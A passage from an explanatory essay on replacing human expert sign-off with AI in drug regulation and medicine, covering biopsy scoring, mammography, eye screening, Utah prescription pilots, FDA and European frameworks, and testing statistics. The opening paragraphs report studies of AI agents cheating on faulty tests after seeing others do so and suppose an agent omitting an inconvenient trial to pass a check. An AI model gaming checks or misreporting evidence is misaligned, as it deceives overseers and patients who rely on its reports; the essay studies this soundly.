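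These results come from programming tasks, mostly with one model, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Like the other agents, people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval, according to research Vaid cites.

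If the FDA used a team of AI agents to assess the heart drug, it would be safest to keep their work separate until each had reached a verdict. If one agent left out an inconvenient trial and its report still passed an automatic check, other agents that could read the report might do the same. Five matching verdicts would then look like strong evidence even though the agents hadn't reached them independently. The agency should also test the agents as a team, since agents that behave well alone may not behave well together.

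### Errors that a reviewer does not expect

AI systems can fail at something elementary in the middle of sophisticated work. A junior doctor who can explain a complicated trial design will normally know what the drug in the trial is, so a senior doctor reviewing the work can sensibly focus on the difficult judgements. A reviewer who checks an AI's work the same way could miss basic errors.

Manoranjan and colleagues describe an experiment by Mo and colleagues, who took evidence from clinical trials and replaced the treatment with something absurd, such as a made-up word or an object with no medical use. Models accepted the substitutions, and when the replacement was a toxic substance, up to 80% of answers gave no sign that anything was wrong. In the study of insistent patients, Gemma-3-27B accepted a disease the researchers had invented in half of the conversations, but Claude Sonnet 5 never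 did.

The location of errors matters even if the total number is the same. Suppose a junior doctor and an AI each make 10 errors in a batch of reports, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors in difficult passages but only 20% in easy ones, which she skims. If all the doctor's errors are in difficult passages, 2 remain after the review, whereas if half of the AI's are in easy passages, 5 remain.

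People can make absurd errors too. Researchers published information about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up, and left obvious signs that it was fake. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots then described it as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three human researchers also cited the fake papers in a journal article, which the journal later retracted. They may have copied the reference without reading it, or taken it from a chatbot.

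Tired people make their own kinds of elementary error, like copying a number into the wrong column or opening the wrong patient's file. Hospitals and review teams have had decades to learn about these errors, and now use checklists and double data entry to guard against them. They could add similar checks for AI once they know its typical errors. For instance, a program could confirm that every drug named in a report appears in an official register, which would catch the made-up word but not the misused poison.

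An AI's different habits can also be useful. Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did, and several models wrote more about whether others could reproduce the work. A person and an AI who look for different faults will find more of them together than two reviewers who look for the same ones.

### Re-runs, logs and mass testing

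Ping and colleagues asked five models 500 medical questions, ten times under each of 48 combinations of conditions, for a total of 1.2 million trials. The models could not remember earlier attempts. No one could run this experiment on doctors, because they would get tired, recognise the questions and guess what the researchers were looking for. So we know in some detail when certain models abandon a correct answer, but very little about when a particular FDA reviewer would.

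However, testers can find only the faults they look for. In the study by Alber and colleagues, the standard tests missed the corrupted training text. Ping and colleagues found that sycophancy varied more from question to question than from model to model, so an agency that tested its AI on the wrong questions could easily conclude that the AI was safe.

A machine can also keep a full log of the documents it received and the calculations it ran. People who invent data or take bribes try not to leave a record. Investigators can use the log to examine a bad verdict and check whether the documents contained a planted instruction. But the log doesn't show why the model reached its conclusion, even if it includes the model's written reasoning.

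Reproducing an AI's verdict exactly requires keeping the same model. Ping and colleagues chose models they could run on their own computers partly because companies may change commercial ones without notice. Li and colleagues warn that provider updates can change their results slightly, even with settings meant to remove randomness. An agency that relied on a commercial AI would need a contract requiring the provider to keep the exact version used for each approval.

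If the agency discovered in 2030 that the AI had been overrating trials that stopped early, it could use that version and the original documents to correct the fault, run every past application again, and list the drugs whose verdicts changed. This is impossible with human experts, so if a retired official had made the same mistake for twenty years, someone would have to reread the files.

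## Where has an AI already taken over a human sign-off?

Regulators and health services already let AI do some of the work that goes into an expert's sign-off, but how much varies widely. A pathologist who uses AI to score liver biopsies must still accept or reject every score, while an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease can give them a result without any doctor looking at the images.

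### Scoring biopsies in drug trials

In December 2025 the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, PathAI's tool for scoring liver biopsies in drug trials for NASH (now called MASH), a fatty liver disease that pathologists often disagree about. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*, any company developing a drug for the disease can now use the tool and rely on its scores when applying for approval.

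Biopsy scores are a surrogate endpoint, so they count as evidence that a drug works. A pathologist scores fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. Patients have one biopsy before treatment and another a year or more later. Trials commonly count the disease as resolved if ballooning has fallen to 0, inflammation has fallen to 0 or 1, and scarring has not worsened. In the main trial of resmetirom, the first drug the FDA approved for NASH, the disease resolved in about 30% of patients on the higher dose and 10% on placebo. The FDA approved the drug largely on its biopsy results, but required the company to show later that patients stay healthier.

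A one-point difference on the ballooning scale can therefore determine whether a patient counts as a success, and inconsistent scoring makes a good drug look weaker. Suppose the disease has resolved in 30% of patients on a drug and 10% on placebo. A pathologist who recognises 80% of the recoveries, and mistakenly sees recovery in 10% of the patients who still have the disease, would report recovery rates of 31% and 17%. The drug's apparent benefit would fall from 20 percentage points to 14.

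Trials try to reduce this problem by having several pathologists read each biopsy. PathAI tested AIM-NASH, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted in early 2025, against such a panel. In EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the correct score is the one two pathologists agreed on, with a third settling disagreements. The main study compared how closely pathologists matched that score when working alone and when using AIM-NASH. With the tool, they did no worse on fat and scarring, within a margin set in advance, and better on inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists disagree most. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review, reports that the study covered more than 1,400 biopsies from four trials. The FDA (2025) is more cautious, saying only that pathologists using the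 tool matched the experts about as well as individual pathologists did.

Since the panel supplied the correct answers, the study could not show that AIM-NASH is more accurate than a panel. It is more consistent, though. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, which describes the tool's development, repeat readings of the same biopsies gave identical scores. An AI can also be consistently wrong, but this does less damage in a randomised trial than in a clinic. If a tool is always slightly too strict about ballooning, the error affects both the drug and placebo groups, so much of it cancels out when researchers compare them.

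The EMA calls AIM-NASH a supplement to the pathologist, not a substitute. The pathologist first confirms that the sample is good enough to score and checks for other abnormalities, then accepts or rejects each of the AI's four scores. The FDA likewise holds pathologists fully responsible for the final reading. This rule makes sense partly because the main study tested pathologists and the AI together, so its results apply to that combination, and to the software version and scanner used. The EMA's acceptance covers one make of scanner and the AI in its current "locked" state, and PathAI may have to apply again if it makes a major change.

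But the EMA requires only one pathologist, where trials have often used two or three. The AI has replaced the other pathologists, whose job was to catch the first one's mistakes. If the remaining pathologist accepts nearly all of the AI's scores, as we would expect from automation bias, the AI is effectively scoring the trial alone.

So far AIM-NASH has been used only in research. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA qualifies 1st AI drug development tool for reading MASH images*, the FDA has not cleared it for diagnosing patients outside trials, and the agency was also considering a liver measurement that needs no biopsy. Researchers have used AIM-NASH to rescore finished trials, and in some cases found benefits that the original pathologists had not found. The AI may be more sensitive, but reanalysing a disappointing trial also tends to turn up benefits, so a new trial that commits in advance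 to using the AI's scores would be better evidence.

### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, conducted there with about 106,000 women, tested whether an AI could make most second readings unnecessary. For half of the women, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms.

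The AI replaced the second reader for most women and selected which women still got one. A radiologist looked at every mammogram and decided whom to call back, jointly with colleagues in difficult cases. In interim results from the first 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled screening.

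| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group, 76 more than screening without AI found, with no increase in false alarms. It is less clear how much the women benefited. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, so most of the extra cancers found at screening would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may have saved some lives, but some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have done harm. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not much worse with AI, and it did.

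The trial also can't separate the effect of removing a reader, which might have made screening worse, from the effect of the AI's help to the remaining reader, which probably made it better. A hospital that used the AI only to save time, and hid the marks and scores from its radiologists, could not count on the same results.

At least one hospital has made a similar change permanent. Capio St Göran in Stockholm replaced one of its two readers with an AI in 2023, after a study there of about 55,600 women. In that study, one radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The AI alone would have found 246. The hospital kept one human reader, although it could have considered removing both based on those results. In 2025, the British government announced a trial of several AI systems on nearly 700,000 women.

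### Results that no doctor reads

In April 2018, the FDA allowed an AI to make a diagnosis without a doctor for the first time. The system, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The AI then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or, if it finds no more than mild disease, repeating the test in a year. It gives no result if the photographs aren't good enough.

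Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, and his colleagues published its main trial in 2018. They tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The staff who took the photographs had no previous experience of doing so and about four hours of training. The researchers compared the AI's results with an independent reading centre's grades of more detailed images taken by specialist photographers. The AI's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the respective minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had agreed with the FDA beforehand.

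In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 200 have the disease, an AI with those scores would refer 174 of the 200 and miss 26. It would also refer about 74 people who don't have the disease. An eye specialist sees everyone the AI refers, so a false alarm means an extra visit for the patient. Nobody checks the other results, so the 26 missed patients have to wait until their next test. The disease usually takes years to threaten a person's sight, so most of them would have another chance to be diagnosed in time if they come back.

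Many people with diabetes don't have the recommended yearly eye examination, so the alternative to the AI test is often no test. Risa Wolf and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2024, of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. Because so many more patients get tested, an AI that misses one case in eight can still find far more disease than referral to a specialist does.

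The FDA has since authorised competing systems, and Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays for the test. Use grew slowly at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues studied US insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for AI eye tests up to mid-2023, though more than 30 million people in the country have diabetes.

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the European safety mark for ChestLink, which writes the final report on chest X-rays it classifies as normal, without a radiologist. Radiologists report on all the others. Oxipit recommends that hospitals introduce ChestLink in stages, first running it on old X-rays, then having radiologists check its reports on new ones, and only then letting it report alone.

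In a 2023 study, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on 1,529 X-rays from Danish hospitals. Of the 1,100 that expert radiologists considered abnormal, the AI classified 10 as normal, and only one of those showed something critical. The original hospital reports had missed 40 of the 617 critical cases. But to miss so few, the AI has to pass most normal X-rays to a radiologist too. It classified only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal, so it would have saved radiologists about 8% of their reports.

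A normal report from ChestLink is wrong more often than its low miss rate suggests. Of the 130 X-rays it called normal, 10, or nearly 8%, were abnormal. The rate should be much lower at a family doctor's clinic, where fewer patients are ill, but a clinic would need to measure it. In 2024 the same group tested another company's software and found that it could be set to miss fewer critical cases than the radiologists' reports did, but its mistakes were on average more serious.

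### Prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has been renewing prescriptions in Utah for about 190 common medicines, under an agreement that temporarily waives some state rules. The AI asks the patient about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and confirms in a pharmacy database that the prescription is valid. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, which lets the patient get the drug, or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

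Utah plans to reduce doctors' role in three phases. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors review the AI's decisions as they happen for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, in which the company checks 10% of cases. Seven months after launch, the pilot was in its first phase, so a doctor was still approving every renewal.

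Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and referred 280 to a doctor. Doctors approved 91% of the recommended renewals at first review and questioned the other 65 or so. After a second doctor reviewed those, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one doctor. Doctors thought 31% of the referred cases had not needed referral.

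The 97% agreement rate is a generous measure. A second doctor reviewed a renewal only if the first had questioned it, so only objections could be overturned. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The reviewers also judged each case from information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new stomach ulcer, the doctor might also approve a dangerous renewal, and the case would count as an agreement.

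Doctronic's AI would have failed, on either figure, the test that another company's AI must pass in its pilot. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* describes an AI that renews psychiatric medicines for stable patients. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 renewals, which allows at most four disagreements, before it can move to the next stage.

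In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. They argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because the doctor has to consider whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right, and whether anything has changed. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list, become dangerous if a patient develops a bleeding ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state has since taken several drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

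Utah refused to suspend the pilot on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good defence of the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what happens when the doctor's review ends. The American College of Physicians (2026) raised the same concern in June. It argued that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that an AI is safe to work alone, and that independent researchers should also check whether it misses important problems or renews drugs it shouldn't. It opposes autonomous renewals until those checks are done.

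About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The office relayed Doctronic's own analysis of cases in which the AI and doctors disagreed, which rated none above a minor to moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit. The office did not yet have solid evidence that patients benefited. Doctronic plausibly argues that many people stop taking their medicines because renewals are hard to get, but the pilot will have to show that its patients miss fewer doses.

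According to Drug Topics (2026), a Doctronic doctor will remain the listed prescriber in the later phases, when the AI decides on renewals independently, and the company has accepted liability for problems that the AI causes. A pharmacist who reads the label will see what looks like an ordinary sign-off. The American College of Radiology and the engineers' society both require the person who signs to have done or directed the work, so neither would accept this arrangement in its own field. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell that doctor, although the renewal does appear in a shared database of medication histories (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

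Since 5 October 2026, another AI in Utah, Nolla Health's app, has been issuing new prescriptions. It treats mild and moderate acne in adults, using photographs of the face and answers to a set of questions. It can choose only from topical treatments approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. In the third, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample. How much 100 or 500 trouble-free cases can prove depends on how rare the feared harm is.

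Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases, but the pilot is too new to have published results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that it only relaxes certain rules and does not endorse the system. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. In July, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot.

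### What the tasks have in common

Whether an AI system works without a doctor seems to depend on the consequences of its mistakes as well as its accuracy. AIM-NASH helped pathologists score ballooning better than they did alone, but a pathologist must still approve each of its scores. The eye system misses about one case in eight, yet it has worked without a doctor since 2018. A wrong result from the eye system affects one patient, who should be tested again within a year, while wrong biopsy scores could help put a useless drug on the market for everyone with the disease.

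The AI systems with the most freedom can make very few decisions, and one of them is always to hand the case to a person. ChestLink can report a normal X-ray but not an abnormal one. Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription but has to pass a doubtful case to a doctor. The developer can therefore make the AI safer by having it hand over more cases, though it then saves less work. Oxipit appears to have accepted that tradeoff. Doctronic may move the other way, since its co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the agreement rates from the first five months will be for a version of the AI that patients no longer use.

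Doctors have usually made the harder decisions before the AI is involved. Someone had diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug before Doctronic's AI received the request, and doctors reviewed Nolla's treatments before the app could offer them. The tasks are also so common that developers can compare thousands of the AI's answers with those of experts, although Utah has let developers collect much of that evidence on patients during its pilots.

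The blood thinners on Doctronic's list fit this pattern badly, because a wrong renewal could kill someone before anybody looked at the case again. The heart drug fits even less well, because similar cases may be few and one wrong approval would affect every patient who takes it. Biosimilars fit better, because an AI could approve the near copies whose laboratory results leave little doubt and send the rest to FDA reviewers, much as ChestLink reports the clearest X-rays and leaves the others to a radiologist.

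## How much testing would justify removing the human?

A wrong verdict on a heart drug could harm every patient who takes it, so the FDA would need strong evidence that an AI is reliable before acting on its judgment alone. Regulators have begun to describe what kind of evidence is needed, but they have mostly avoided saying how much is enough.

### The FDA's draft framework

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for companies that want to use an AI's output as evidence about a drug. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) asks them to follow seven steps:

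1. Define the question that the AI will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the AI's exact role and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the AI.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the AI is adequate for that use.

The third step determines how demanding the others are. In it, the FDA uses a matrix to combine ratings of model influence (how much the AI's output counts relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad a wrong decision would be).

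In the FDA's first example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after a dose. The company now wants an AI to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other initial data, and to send the low-risk ones home. The AI's influence is high because nothing else would inform that decision. The consequence of an error is also high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help. The overall risk is therefore high.

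In the second example, an AI examines images of every vial of Drug B, an injection, to check the volume. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch. This makes the AI's influence low and the overall risk medium.

The consequence rating depends only on the decision, so a company can't lower it by using the AI differently. If the evidence for an AI falls short, the company can instead reduce the AI's influence on the decision by adding other evidence. Removing a human check increases that influence, so an AI that works alone needs stronger evidence than one that advises a doctor. The FDA also wants companies to evaluate the person and the AI together if they will work together. By the same logic, good results from a doctor using an AI wouldn't justify removing the doctor.

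The FDA asks for stricter performance criteria when the risk is high, but it gives no figures. Its guidance covers only AI that companies and other outside parties use, so it doesn't address when an AI could take over the work of the FDA's own reviewers.

The FDA's guidance on AI in drug development is still a draft, although the public comment period closed in April 2025 (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*). The agency's leadership has changed several times since then. Commissioner Marty Makary, who promoted AI throughout the agency, resigned in May 2026, and its chief AI officer has also left. Makary's temporary successor resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner will replace him, also temporarily (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026,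 *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

Tala Fakhouri, who helped write the guidance before leaving the FDA, told the trade publication PharmaVoice in July that policy on companies' use of AI had not changed, and that even the fastest new guidance would probably take a year. So far, the turnover seems to have added uncertainty without changing the framework. Fakhouri has also told the reporter Brittany Trang that companies read the guidance as conservatively as possible, although it was meant to be flexible. Their caution is understandable, because a company that doesn't know how much testing is enough has good reason to do more than it needs to.

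### Europe's draft rules for medicine factories

European regulators are stricter about the type of AI. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of inspectorates, have consulted on *Annex 22*, a draft covering AI in medicine manufacturing. For uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. It would therefore exclude large language models from those uses.

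The draft also sets a minimum standard, which the FDA's draft does not. An AI must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs. Hospitals would find this difficult, because few measure how many errors their reviewers catch. The standard can also be low. For example, an AI that scored ballooning in liver biopsies would not have to perform very well to match human pathologists.

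Under these rules, a manufacturer may test an AI less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. But it then has to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task, and may have to arrange a review of every output.

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The exclusion of language models may be lifted. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in June and July on the safeguards that would be needed to allow them. The agency asked the experts whether there are any critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

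### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI has judged n cases without an error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

If an AI makes no mistakes in n test cases, statisticians can use the rule of three to put an upper limit of 3/n on its error rate, with 95% confidence. An AI with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all n cases without a mistake.

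| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows match the stages of Utah's acne pilot. Testing at those stages would give reassurance about a common mistake, such as choosing too strong a cream, but little about an allergic reaction that affects one patient in 5,000. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the AI would then need about 47,000 cases to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

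For the heart drug, the main obstacle is a shortage of suitable test cases. If only one in ten similar drugs works, the AI needs a specificity of 99.5% to justify its 95% confidence. To demonstrate that specificity, it would have to reject 600 ineffective drugs in a row. Companies may not test that many heart drugs in decades.

### Disasters too rare to test for

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software, where a common target for the most critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that a program met this target. By the rule of three, the test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 300 years with 1,000 copies of the program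 running simultaneously.

Engineers can also run several separately written programs and use the majority result. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two would rarely fail in the same hour. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that this depends on the failures being independent, and that checking independence would take as much testing as checking the whole system. A panel of AI systems has the same problem, and AI systems' errors are known to overlap.

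Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. The program may be far more reliable than that, but we can't tell that from its test record. They also doubted that good design practices could supply the missing evidence, because nobody knows precisely how much such practices reduce failures.

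Most medical decisions don't require an error rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Hospitals can collect enough mammograms to measure the errors that matter. Drug approval is harder to test because one very bad decision could harm hundreds of thousands of people, and an agency makes too few decisions to rule out a small chance of such a decision, whether the reviewer is an AI or a human. That is a reason to make bad approvals easier to detect and reverse, whoever makes them.

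### How a good record can mislead

The rule of three is valid only if future cases resemble the test cases. Bhandari describes a client whose AI classified incidents in medicine factories by risk. It had learned from a site that made sterile products and relied on words like "sterile". At a packaging site, where those words were missing, it rated every incident medium or low, though some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the staff who approved it. They noticed the mistake only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

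Errors also tend to cluster among cases from the same place. If errors within a clinic have a correlation of just 0.05, 100 cases from that clinic carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Finding no errors in 10,000 cases from 100 such clinics would put the upper bound on the error rate at roughly 0.18%, six times the 0.03% that the rule of three gives for independent cases.

A model may also have seen the test questions, or their answers, during training. Annex 22 would keep the people who build a model away from its test data. That is feasible for a model trained on photographs of vials, but much harder for a language model trained on a large share of the internet.

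Reusing a test causes a subtler problem. If a developer tries 20 versions of an AI on the same 100 cases, and each has a true error rate of 3%, each version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their errors are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and the developer may well choose that one. Annex 22 would therefore require a record of how many times anyone has used the test data.

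Errors can also go unnoticed. If reviewers detect only one mistake in five, a clean record over n cases shows only that the error rate is below 15/n, rather than 3/n, so 500 clean cases are compatible with a rate of 3%. If the AI is assessing drugs meant to prevent deaths over ten years, almost all the mistakes in its recent verdicts would still be undetected.

Even a sound record of accuracy can go out of date without any change to the AI, because the cases it receives may start to differ from those it learned from. This is called data drift. For example, patients in new heart trials may already be taking better drugs than patients in older trials were, which leaves less room for another drug to help.

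Updates are a problem because a new version may fail on cases the old one got right. At 500 cases a week, an AI would need 60 weeks to complete 30,000, and by then its developer would probably have replaced it. The FDA says a change may require a company to repeat some of the seven steps, including the tests. Under Annex 22, a manufacturer would have to justify any decision not to retest.

Makers of AI medical devices can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for updates, so that they don't need a new submission for each one. Henderson writes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that no equivalent exists for drugs. Agencies could rerun logged cases on each new version to see which verdicts changed, but this is a weaker test if the new version was trained on those cases.

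### Getting better evidence

A randomised trial against current practice avoids several of these problems. Researchers assign patients at random to the AI or to the usual doctors, then compare what happens to them. Unlike a study of how often an AI agrees with doctors, a trial can show that the AI is better than the doctors, or that both are missing something.

Trials still can't measure very rare harms. A trial with the usual statistical standards needs about 2,300 patients in each group to distinguish a 1% rate of harm from a 2% rate, and about 235,000 in each group to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000.

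Staged release, as in the Utah pilots, limits the damage while the evidence builds. A hospital can start with a silent stage, in which it records the AI's verdicts without acting on them. The size of each later stage should depend on the results of the previous one. After 500 cases without an error, the error rate could still be 0.6%, so releasing the AI to 5,000 patients could produce 30 errors. If 30 would be too many, the next stage should be smaller. The hospital should also decide in advance which results would send the AI back a stage, because the pressure to continue will grow as more people rely on it.

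Once the AI works alone, random audits can detect drift and bad updates. A hospital that audits 2% of its 50,000 cases a year examines 1,000, and if it finds no errors, the AI's error rate is probably below 0.3%. The hospital should also group the results by clinic and type of patient, which is how Bhandari's client found its mistake.

An AI can also hand over the cases it is unsure about. Annex 22 suggests that a model should mark a result "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Suppose an AI would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 cases in which it is least confident. If it sends those 200 to a doctor, it makes only 10 errors in the remaining 800, and its error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. This works only if the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong, so audits should include cases in which it was confident.

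These methods suit mammograms and prescriptions much better than drug approvals. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so auditing 2% of them would mean checking one approval a year.

### Comparing the harm with and without a reviewer

An AI doesn't have to be free of errors to replace a reviewer. It has to leave patients better off than they would be with her, and her work takes time in which some patients go without an effective drug. For each arrangement, an agency could estimate

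expected harm = harm from wrong approvals + harm from wrong rejections + harm from delay

The agency should remove the reviewer only if the total is lower without her, even when it assumes the worst error rates consistent with the test results.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agency receives applications for 100 heart drugs, of which 60 work and 40 don't. A drug that works prevents 50 deaths a month. A wrong approval causes 2,000 deaths before the agency withdraws the drug. A wrong rejection keeps a working drug off the market for two years, which causes 1,200 deaths. The reviewer catches three of the AI's four wrong approvals but also rejects one more working drug, and her review takes two months.

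| Source of harm | AI alone | AI, then reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 | 1 × 2,000 = 2,000 |
| Wrong rejections | 3 × 1,200 = 3,600 | 4 × 1,200 = 4,800 |
| Delay to good drugs | 0 | 56 × 100 = 5,600 |
| Total deaths | 11,600 | 12,400 |

On these figures, the agency would save 800 lives by removing the reviewer, even though she prevents three of the four worst mistakes. The deaths from delay are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients earlier approval would have saved. If she could finish in one month, total deaths with her review would fall to 9,600, and she should stay.

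The case for removing the reviewer is also weak because the AI's error rate is uncertain. Suppose the agency estimated that rate from a test in which the AI endorsed 4 of 40 ineffective drugs. The true rate could then be as high as 21%, or between eight and nine wrong approvals. At that rate, there would be about 20,800 deaths without her and 14,700 with her if she still caught three-quarters of the wrong approvals. Even five wrong approvals would justify keeping her. Under the rule, the agency should keep her until it has tested the AI on more drugs.

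The agency may do better than either column by letting the AI's approvals take effect at once and having the reviewer examine them over the next two months. Good drugs would then reach patients without delay. If the 2,000 deaths from a wrong approval are spread evenly over two years, the three bad drugs she catches would cause about 500 deaths before she stopped them. The total would be about 7,300, well below that of either column. But agencies find it hard to withdraw a drug that patients already take, and a reviewer who knows this may be more reluctant to reject it. She would then catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, which would reduce the advantage.

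## Who answers when a claim validated by a machine is false?

In the example of the 100 heart drugs, removing the reviewer saved 800 lives overall, but the AI still approved four bad drugs, which killed 8,000 people. Their families would want an explanation, compensation, and some assurance that it wouldn't happen again. Knowing that keeping the reviewer had a higher expected death toll would be little comfort to them.

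Accountability provides four things that accuracy alone does not: a reason for validators to be careful, an explanation for people harmed by a false claim, compensation for those people, and a way to remove validators who do the job badly. The same person doesn't have to provide all four. Patients generally can't sue an FDA official personally over an approval, and US law also protects the agency from most lawsuits over its judgements, so they sue the manufacturer. The official still has to defend the decision to superiors, and sometimes to Congress, and may lose their job. If an AI took over that work, patients harmed by the heart drug could seek compensation much as they do now, but nobody might be able to tell them why the agency had believed the drug worked.

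### Blame without control

We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because they control it. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this fails for machines that learn, because their makers cannot, even in principle, predict how they will behave, and so cannot fairly be held responsible. For instance, an AI might overrate trials that stopped early even though no programmer told it to. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs and nobody can justly answer for it.

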